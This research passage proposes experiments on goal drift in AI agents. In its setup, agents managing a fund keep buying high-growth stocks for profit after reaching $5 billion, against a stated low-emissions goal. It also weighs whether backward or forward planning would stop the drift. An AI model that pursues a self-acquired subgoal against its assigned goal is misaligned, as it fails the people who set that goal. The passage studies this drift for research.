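A better experiment would vary the reminder and the record separately. Four copies of an agent would start with the same portfolio, just after the fund reached $5 billion. Two would see the full record and two would see a short, neutral summary, and one copy in each pair would be reminded of the goal. If replacing the record with a summary stopped the drift and the reminder did not, imitation would be the likely cause. If, of the two copies given the summary, only the one without a reminder kept buying high-growth stocks, the subgoal would have persisted with almost nothing to imitate.

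The direction of planning could matter here, but none of these experiments compared backward and forward planning. An agent that worked back from low emissions before every decision would find that the fund already had its $5 billion, so it would have no reason to pursue profit. A forward planner that checked each plan against the final goal would also stop pursuing profit. Asking an agent to plan backward every quarter would also remind it of its goal each time, so a fair comparison would have to give the forward planner the same reminder.
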